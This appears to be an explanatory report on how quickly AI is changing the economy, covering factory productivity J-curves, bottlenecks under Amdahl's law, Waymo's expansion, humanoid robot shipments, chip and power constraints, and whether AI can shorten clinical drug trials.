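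Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants. McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing plants that a shortage of AI skills had held back with plants that it hadn't. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44 percent for plants whose decision to use AI depended on those skills. That figure is too large to describe the typical adopter, and they don't claim that it does. It is also valid only if AI skills affect productivity solely through the use of AI, which is hard to be sure of.

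Much of the early loss in these factories was real, whereas in the simple J-curve model it exists only in the statistics. Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods on the factory floor, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well for them.

Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. But these comparisons cover only businesses that survived, so they probably make the recovery look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues also can't tell how long the loss lasts, because they don't know what year each plant adopted AI.

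Most firms have yet to see generative AI affect their productivity. Coyle and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and others of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity. Most of the executives used AI for less than two hours a week, so the most likely explanation may be that firms use it too little to make a noticeable difference, rather than a J-curve or a useless technology.

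Peck also reports a harsher verdict from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside the tech sector. He based this on flat revenue per worker and profit margins at large listed companies, excluding the seven biggest tech firms. These averages mix heavy users of AI with firms that barely use it. Competition may also have led firms to pass some of the gains on to customers as lower prices, which would keep both measures flat even if AI were saving work.

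### Delay or no benefit?

A theory that predicts losses first and gains later is hard to disprove, because rising productivity can be taken as a sign that the technology works and falling productivity as a sign that firms are investing. Esposito and Zhang faced this problem in their study of American payroll records up to the first quarter of 2026. They found no sign that jobs had changed differently in industries more exposed to language models. Their model of gradual adoption predicts this, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

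The J-curve can still be tested, because the hidden investment has to be large enough to account for the missing growth and has to keep increasing. If firms divert 1 percent of output to redesigning work this year, measured growth is about one percentage point lower. If they divert 1 percent again next year, growth that year is unaffected, because output was already lower by that amount. Hiding one point of growth every year for five years would require diverting about 5 percent of output by the fifth year, or roughly one worker in 20 preparing the firm for AI full-time. Surveys of how employees spend their time could show whether firms are diverting that much work.

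The losses must also end. The firm in the example gives up $1.3 million of goods over two years and then gains $0.3 million a year, so it breaks even just over four years after the redesign ends. Researchers could group firms by the year they adopted AI and check whether the earliest adopters are the first to pull ahead. The groups would have to include firms that closed or gave up on AI.

Spending is a less reliable guide to whether firms benefit from AI. Firms that get nothing from it should eventually stop paying, but executives under pressure from their boards may keep paying for AI that doesn't work, and others may cancel a useful tool because they never reorganised around it. Slok says companies outside tech are already pulling back, but the share of American firms that use AI has kept rising.

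An experiment could separate the two explanations much better. A company with many similar branches could give all of them the same AI and redesign the work in half of them, chosen at random. If reorganisation delays the gains, the redesigned branches should do worse at first and then overtake the others. If AI is of little use, they would also do worse at first but never overtake the others.

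## How much do physical tasks and supplies slow change?

AI speeds up work on a computer much more than it speeds up building, moving or testing physical things. Suppose an engineering firm needs 100 days to develop a new pump: 80 to design it on a computer and 20 to build and test a prototype. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. Even if the design work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so speeding up design alone can make the project at most five times as fast.

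In general, if AI makes a share s of a process k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. The steps that stay slow are bottlenecks.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Whole process, if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instant |
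|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

A tenfold improvement in AI makes little difference in the top rows, which supports the case for slow change. The bottom rows support the case for fast change, because with AI that is 100 times as fast, automating the last 1 percent of the process doubles its speed, as much as automating the first 50 percent did.

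The formula also assumes that the firm keeps its old process. With good simulations, the firm might need one prototype instead of three. AI gives it more reason to try this, because halving the prototype work would shorten the 28-day project by 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for the original project.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. They call a task a weak link if doing more of other tasks can't make up for a shortage of it. For example, hiring more architects can't make up for a shortage of bricklayers. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined what would happen if AI automated both production and research. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI could in principle make growth accelerate without limit, but sectors that are hard to improve would hold it back.

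How much physical tasks and supplies slow change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of one thing and less of another when relative prices change. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of an economy's work 100 times as productive, and everyone stays in the same job. If the elasticity is one half, output rises 4.8-fold, as in Amdahl's law. If the elasticity is one, output rises about 40-fold. If workers can instead move freely into the tasks that AI hasn't improved, output rises about 13-fold even at the lower elasticity.

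In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used a model of this kind to study past growth in important American industries. They found that machines' productivity at a given task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which improved quickly. If AI works the same way, much of the gain from automating a task will come in the years afterwards.

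The paper's forecasts vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that the economy is growing by 13 percent a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 percent because he expects automation to happen sooner. All these forecasts allow for weak links, so much of the disagreement is about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks.

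The weak-link argument can also mislead if economists define tasks by what machines do today. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so by Amdahl's law unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. That estimate is reasonable if people just get more of the software they already have. But software that can drive a truck or run a warehouse does work that isn't counted in the 2 percent.

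*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that if AI will eventually do everything but affects growth only slowly, some tasks must be far harder to automate than others. Physical tasks are the obvious candidates. Roboticists have long noticed that it is easier to build a machine that plays chess than one that folds a shirt, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this pattern into a model of growth. If at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people will keep doing some of the work however much computing power there is. But the model assumes that such a task exists, and nobody has shown that one does.

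Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its harms. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented example of AI moving from demonstration to paid physical work. Waymo, the leading American self-driving company, began as a Google project in 2009.

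| Year | Milestone | Main obstacle to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Five driverless vehicles finish a 132-mile desert race | Traffic and pedestrians |
| 2015 | A Google car carries a passenger, alone, on public roads in Austin | Rare and unexpected events |
| 2018 | Waymo starts paid rides near Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver | Evidence that the car is safe without one |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides near Phoenix to the public | Denser cities and permits |
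| 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco | Vehicles, staff and further permits |
| 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas | – |

Most of the delay with self-driving cars came before they were good enough to sell. A car that handles an ordinary street well may still come across a mattress on the road, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Each of these events is rare, but a large fleet encounters some of them every day, and a mistake can kill someone.

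Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving than making it safe. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 250 million miles of driving would lead to three deaths on average, with a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the time of the safety figures reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). But the company kept changing its software during those miles, so the early ones are weaker evidence about the current version.

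Less serious crashes happen often enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers sooner. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points out that the comparison is complicated because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to work with than data for human drivers. California's regulator, which counts any contact, however minor, puts Waymo's rate at 6.0 collisions per million miles. But the institute found a roughly threefold gap, which some errors in the comparison probably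 wouldn't erase.

Permission then spread one place at a time. In August 2026, California approved service across 18 counties, up from five in Waymo's previous filings. The following month, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Many of these services are small. Denver and San Antonio had only dozens of Waymo's cars each, while San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had more than 2,600 between them, according to Bloomberg estimates (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

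Waymo also needs more cars because it plans to enter another dozen American cities and ten other countries, which are listed in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company has borrowed $5 billion and wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. To reach that number, it would have to double its fleet about every six months. Waymo reportedly hoped to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, and it needs more remote operators as well, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

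Demand may not keep up with a growing fleet. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed Waymo's filings with the state regulator. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier, but weekly rides were only about 8 percent above their April peak. Rides had fallen over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. From July to September, nearly half of its cars' miles in the state were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into position for new areas. Remote staff also had to help a car about four times per 100 rides.

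Waymo's cars covered 33 million of the roughly 80 billion miles Californians drive every three months, about 0.04 percent. Two decades after the desert race, driverless cars work well and have paying customers, but they have hardly changed how people travel. The next doublings should be easier than the first, because Waymo can copy its software to every new car and already has years of safety data.

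### Robots in late 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted almost 25,000 worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments at over 40,000. The sources may disagree about whether a robot with arms and a head but wheels instead of legs is a humanoid.

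All of them found very fast growth. In June, Morgan Stanley had already raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments of humanoid robots from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Counterpoint, another research firm, counted 22,000 robots worldwide in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, manufacturers would be shipping a million a year by late 2028. For comparison, factories install about half a million conventional industrial robots a year, mostly arms that repeat a fixed movement.

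Few of the new humanoid robots do ordinary work. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, teaching and collecting data to train other robots, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). About 19 percent guided visitors or served shoppers, 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehouses. These last two groups total roughly 4,000 robots. Some of them do real jobs, such as those the market leader, AgiBot, has placed on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, while others are being tested.

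Factories need robots to finish almost every task without help, and shipment numbers don't measure how often they do. A robot that handles one part every 30 seconds and succeeds 99 percent of the time will fail about once an hour. If each failure stops the line until a person fixes it, the factory may save nothing.

The price of the hardware is probably a smaller obstacle. According to *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese companies make almost all humanoids, thanks to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and state support. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and a simpler model at $5,900 in 2025. A $16,000 robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for two years would cost $2 an hour, before power and repairs. At that price, factories would buy as many as they could get if the robots could do most of what a worker does.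 These small models can't lift much, and robots for heavy work cost more, but the low price suggests that limited ability is holding robots back. Ability could improve quickly, since companies can send better control software to robots that customers already own.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of making robots, their numbers could grow exponentially. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of such growth. AI would first direct human workers. Robots would then replace those workers in fully automated factories, and eventually tiny machines would build things from individual atoms.

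*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold when AI directs human labour. In this estimate, individual workers become twice as productive, organisations become three times as effective, and twice as many people do manual work, presumably because AI has taken over office jobs. The organisational gain is the largest and least certain, because factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and AI would have to run firms outright for them to reorganise much faster.

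In the automated stage, the important figure is how long robots take to double both their own number and the factories, mines and power stations that support them. Suppose a robot and its share of all this take 10,000 hours of robot work to build, and a robot works 7,000 hours a year. Each robot then builds 0.7 of a new one a year, and the new robots help build more, so the number doubles about every year. If robots spend half their time making other goods, doubling takes about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of around a year is possible with current physical technology if AI can do all the thinking. They expect it to shorten as robots and factories improve. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

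Even in this account, physical change lags behind AI. In the newsletter version of their essay, Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but building millions of humanoid robots will take years, even after somebody designs a perfect one.

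Critics of the argument doubt that supplies could keep up. A new mine takes about three years to build, even where the ore is easy to reach. This doesn't by itself rule out yearly doubling, because robots could begin enough mines today to supply eight times as many robots in three years. But they would have to spend much of their time on mines that weren't producing yet, and move on to poorer deposits as the best ones ran out. Permits and local opposition could also delay new mines by years.

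A single missing input could also stop the doubling. If robots can make everything except one kind of bearing, the number of robots can grow only as fast as the supply of that bearing. Today's shipment figures are weak evidence of whether robots will overcome this limit, because the robots counted came from factories that depend on people. The figures do show that manufacturers can quadruple output in a year while output is still small.

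### Chips and power

An infected person's cells make more of the virus, so it can spread without factories. AI software is just as easy to copy, but each use requires chip time and electricity.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains how hardware limits the number of people who can use an AI model at once. To write one token of text with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has to read about 500 gigabytes of the model from memory, which takes about a thousandth of a second. The rack can use the same reading for many people at once, so extra users barely slow it down until there are roughly 870 of them. Beyond that, the chips are already calculating as fast as they can, so adding users makes everyone wait longer.

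Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with this model. The high figure is for short requests, and the low figure is for requests in which an AI agent reads the equivalent of a long book. Agents therefore use far more computing power than people who ask a chatbot for a recipe.

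The supply of AI chips is growing quickly. The total computing power of those sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some of the growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of its shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips have also improved more at running agents than at raw calculation. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

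Demand may be growing faster still. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people use was growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply in about a year and a half even if supply had started out five times as large. The estimate is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of those tokens comes from large models rather than small, cheap ones. But companies have already had to ration. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

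A chip shortage limits how heavily people use AI more than how many people use it. When the largest models become scarce, their price rises, and people with simple requests can switch to smaller models, which improve every year. If agents ran on cheap models, there could soon be almost 2 billion of them, according to the upper estimate in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A chip shortage also can't be the reason most workers use AI so little, because the share of American working hours that AI assists has grown by only about 28 percent a year, far more slowly than computing capacity. The shortage matters mainly to programmers and others who would run many agents all day, though it would matter to everyone if whole firms began to work that way.

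Electricity could become a tighter limit than chips. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and companies have built working data centres on empty land in under two years.

Connecting to the grid takes longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 took almost five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Large data centres can also wait several years, because a utility may have to build new lines and substations for them. Some companies avoid the queue by generating power on site, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis in 2024. So many companies now want to do this that the makers of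 large gas turbines have waiting lists of several years.

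## Why do human trials take years, and can AI shorten them?

A new drug typically spends about ten years in human trials and regulatory review, and so far AI has mainly shortened the work that comes before trials. Some of that time is hard to avoid. For example, researchers testing a drug to prevent heart attacks have to wait until enough participants have had one. Much of the rest is spent finding patients, signing contracts with hospitals and raising money.

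### From target to approval

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within three to five years of diagnosis. Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that they think drives the disease, and then look for a compound that acts on it. Insilico Medicine used AI for both steps in developing rentosertib. It went from looking for a target to choosing a compound in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The industry norm is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

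Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose, usually in healthy people. Insilico tested rentosertib in 78 volunteers and finished this phase 30 months after it began looking for a target, AJMC reports. Phase 2 trials check whether a drug seems to work in patients. In rentosertib's phase 2 trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air they could breathe out rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo, according to Insilico Medicine. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

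Phase 3 trials test whether a drug works, and is safe enough, in a larger group. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, 15 months after the Phase 2 results appeared in a journal. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Recruitment will probably take most of the other two years, with each centre enrolling an average of one patient every three or four months.

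The table combines typical figures for each phase from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2011–2020 averages from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association. The average times are BIO's, and the last column covers both sets of figures.

| Stage | People | Length of a trial | Average time at this stage | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | several months | 2.3 years | 52–70% |
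| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | 29–33% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 3.3 years | 25–58% |
| Review | – | – | 1.3 years | 91% |

Only 6 to 9 percent of drugs get through all three phases, according to figures from the FDA and BIO, which disagree about how many pass Phase 3. Drugs also spend far longer in the early stages than the trials take. A Phase 1 trial lasts several months, but the average drug needs more than two years to get past that stage, because its developer has to plan the trial, recruit volunteers, analyse the results and pay for the next trial.

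If a drug takes 15 years from target to approval and AI cuts the search for a compound from four years to 18 months, the whole process gets only a sixth shorter. The same bottleneck problem limits physical work.

### How many heart attacks does a trial need?

Suppose a company thinks its drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 percent. It gives the drug to a random half of the patients and a placebo to the rest, then waits until there have been enough heart attacks to tell the two groups apart. The number it needs is roughly

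4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln h)²

Here h is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, in this case 0.75. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the drug does nothing. The 1.28 gives the trial 90 percent power, or a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is 508 heart attacks.

If the trial has 5,000 patients and 5 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack each year, there will be about 125 heart attacks a year in the placebo group and 94 in the treatment group. The trial will then reach 508 heart attacks about 2.3 years after everyone has joined, or slightly later because each patient counts only once.

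| Trial | Heart attacks needed | Heart attacks per year | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 patients, 5% yearly risk, drug cuts risk by 25% | 508 | 219 | 2.3 years |
| Same, but the drug cuts risk by 50% | 88 | 188 | 6 months |
| Same as the first, but patients have a 10% yearly risk | 508 | 438 | 14 months |
| Same as the first, but with 10,000 patients | 508 | 438 | 14 months |

A more effective drug shortens a trial the most. If a drug cut the risk of a heart attack by only 10 percent, the trial would need about 3,800 heart attacks to detect the benefit, so three quarters of the 5,000 patients would have to have one. Choosing patients at higher risk also helps, although the results may not apply to healthier people. Doubling the number of patients saves less time than it seems to, because the company has to find them first.

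Recruitment and follow-up overlap because some early patients have heart attacks while others are still joining. If recruiting the 5,000 patients takes two years, the whole trial lasts about 3.3 years. Recruiting them in one year would shorten the trial by only six months.

The company could avoid most of the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as cholesterol that is supposed to predict what happens to the patient later. If the drug shifts that measurement by half a standard deviation, about 170 patients are enough, and the trial may need only 12 weeks. But the company would not know whether the drug prevents heart attacks.

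### Amodei's case for a compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, argues in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring about the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He counts from the point when AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

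Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on skill than on slow experiments. A small number of researchers make many of them, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be a general gene-editing tool. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

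Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows trials, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work and therefore need huge studies. The heart-attack example supports him, since doubling the drug's effect cut follow-up from 28 months to six. He thinks a very good drug could go through the whole process in about a year. He argues that this is fast enough to transform medicine within a decade, because many drugs can be in trials at once and each disease needs only "a few tries".

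This argument depends more on the estimate that a round of trials takes one year than on the number of trials running at once. At that pace, researchers can learn from four failures and still succeed in the fifth year. If a round takes ten years, hardly any drugs will reach patients within the decade, even if ten times as many enter trials. Trials for the same disease also compete for patients, who are already hard to find.

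### What drug-development researchers reply

Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to reform trials, says in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to test it. Teslo is responding to an interview in which he repeated the one-year estimate.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older people. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats whose ovaries have been removed, and the results predict the effect in people unusually well. Almost 84 percent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a Phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

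Teslo is right that a higher chance of success doesn't shorten a trial. But a larger effect does, and Amodei's argument is mainly about drugs with large effects. Large effects are hard to achieve when good drugs already exist. If an older drug halves the rate of fractures, a trial that compares a new drug with it will see half as many fractures in the comparison group as it would in an untreated group.

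Each new drug has to beat a back catalogue of cheap old ones, which Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst who now runs a biotech company, calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. It is one of his explanations for Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he says that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a fall of roughly 99 percent, and has been flat since. Over the same period, researchers became much better at reading DNA, working out the shapes of proteins and screening compounds. Scannell asks why AI should raise the output of new drugs when those improvements didn't.

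Scannell himself thinks the animals and cells used in early tests predict human results poorly. About 90 percent of drugs fail in people, though most presumably worked in the laboratory. According to his research, raising the correlation between laboratory and patient results by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds. AI that learns from poor laboratory models will therefore produce wrong answers faster. He is enthusiastic about companies that combine AI with realistic biology or patient data, but he calls the wilder forecasts "preposterous". He was responding to optimists in general, not to Amodei's essay.

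Amodei could reply that sequencing machines improved only one step of research, while the AI he imagines would do everything a biologist does, including inventing better laboratory models. This reply is stronger against the argument from history than against Teslo's point that AI needs data from people to learn what works in people. Those data come from trials, so AI can learn what works in people only as fast as researchers run trials.

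Amodei's timetable is therefore most plausible for diseases in which doctors can see within weeks whether a treatment works, and least plausible for ageing and other slow processes. Companies already prefer quick trials. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts surrogate endpoints, which shorten trials, for blood cancers, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours.

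### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026. Investors and companies put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024, according to the newsletter Transformer.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that in a third trial, it cleared the skin completely in 36.5 percent of patients, compared with 13.9 percent for an older drug of the same type. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

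It is doubtful that zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulations, and the drug's target was already known. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

Zasocitinib is still a useful test of Amodei's one-year estimate. It has a large effect, and doctors can see the result on a patient's skin within four months. But Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the drug will have taken about seven years to reach a decision. Seven years isn't the minimum, because nobody was working with the urgency of Covid, but it shows that a large effect and quick results don't make the usual process fast.

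Recruitment is also slow for GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. Its two Phase 3 trials need 786 people each. The first patient joined in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

Other AI drugs have failed. One that Verge Genomics found for the nerve disease ALS didn't get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. AI drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but Bilodeau warns that this advantage may not last. In a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues, 80 to 90 percent passed Phase 1, but of the very few that had reached Phase 2, only about 40 percent passed, which is close to the usual rate. This is probably because AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, which helps in Phase 1, while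 Phase 2 also tests whether the drug's target matters to the disease. A well-designed molecule with the wrong target will still fail there.

### How did Covid vaccines take less than a year?

Moderna gave the first volunteer its Covid vaccine on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, for emergency use on 11 December. These are the nine months that Amodei cites. Full approval followed in August 2021.

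The Covid-19 vaccine companies saved time mostly by taking financial risks. They planned large trials before the small ones had finished and made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, often with government money or guaranteed orders. Regulators read the data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application. The companies also built on decades of mRNA research, and earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccines imitate.

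The Covid epidemic made the vaccine trials faster. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people, and their final analysis used 170 cases of Covid, 162 of them in the placebo group. People in that group fell ill at a rate of about 7 percent a year, so an average of six weeks' follow-up after the second dose was enough. At a tenth of that rate, the follow-up would have taken more than a year. Oxford University's researchers had this problem when infections fell in Britain in the summer of 2020. Trials in Brazil and South Africa, where the virus was spreading faster, helped supply the missing cases.

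The companies still compared their vaccines with a placebo in randomised trials and followed volunteers for safety. On 9 November Pfizer announced that its vaccine seemed more than 90 percent effective. It had to wait until later that month to apply for authorisation, because the FDA wanted half the volunteers to have at least two months' follow-up after their last dose.

Amodei thinks the Covid-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months. Two months after its first injection, Moderna had reported promising antibodies in eight volunteers. That evidence looks sufficient in hindsight, but CureVac's vaccine, which also used mRNA to imitate the spike protein, was only 48 percent effective. Researchers could have learned more in a few months by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but this would have exposed healthy people to a disease with no reliable treatment.

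Longer trials would not reliably have found the rarest side effects, because the trials had too few volunteers. AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people, so a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could easily have had no cases. Doctors found the problem after millions of people had received the vaccine. Good monitoring after approval is more likely to detect such rare harms than a longer trial.

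### Faster rules and the case for caution

Several regulators are trying to shorten the process. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers and promised their holders a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, rather than two, would normally be enough for approval. That change reduces the expense and the number of patients needed more than it reduces the time, because companies often run both trials at once, as Generate Biomedicines is doing.

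Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start dosing patients in about half the time American sites take. Britain's new trial rules, in force since April 2026, include a notification route for some lower-risk trials.

Surrogate endpoints could save much more time. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, and blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process. The FDA accepted the surrogate in December 2025, so developers of osteoporosis drugs can now measure bone density after two years instead of counting fractures for three to five.

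However, relying on a bad surrogate can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, they found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

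Some harms also take time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, after five years on the market, because a trial had found extra heart attacks and strokes. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of use, so a one-year trial could easily have missed it. This problem matters less for a vaccine that people receive once or twice than for a pill they may take for decades.

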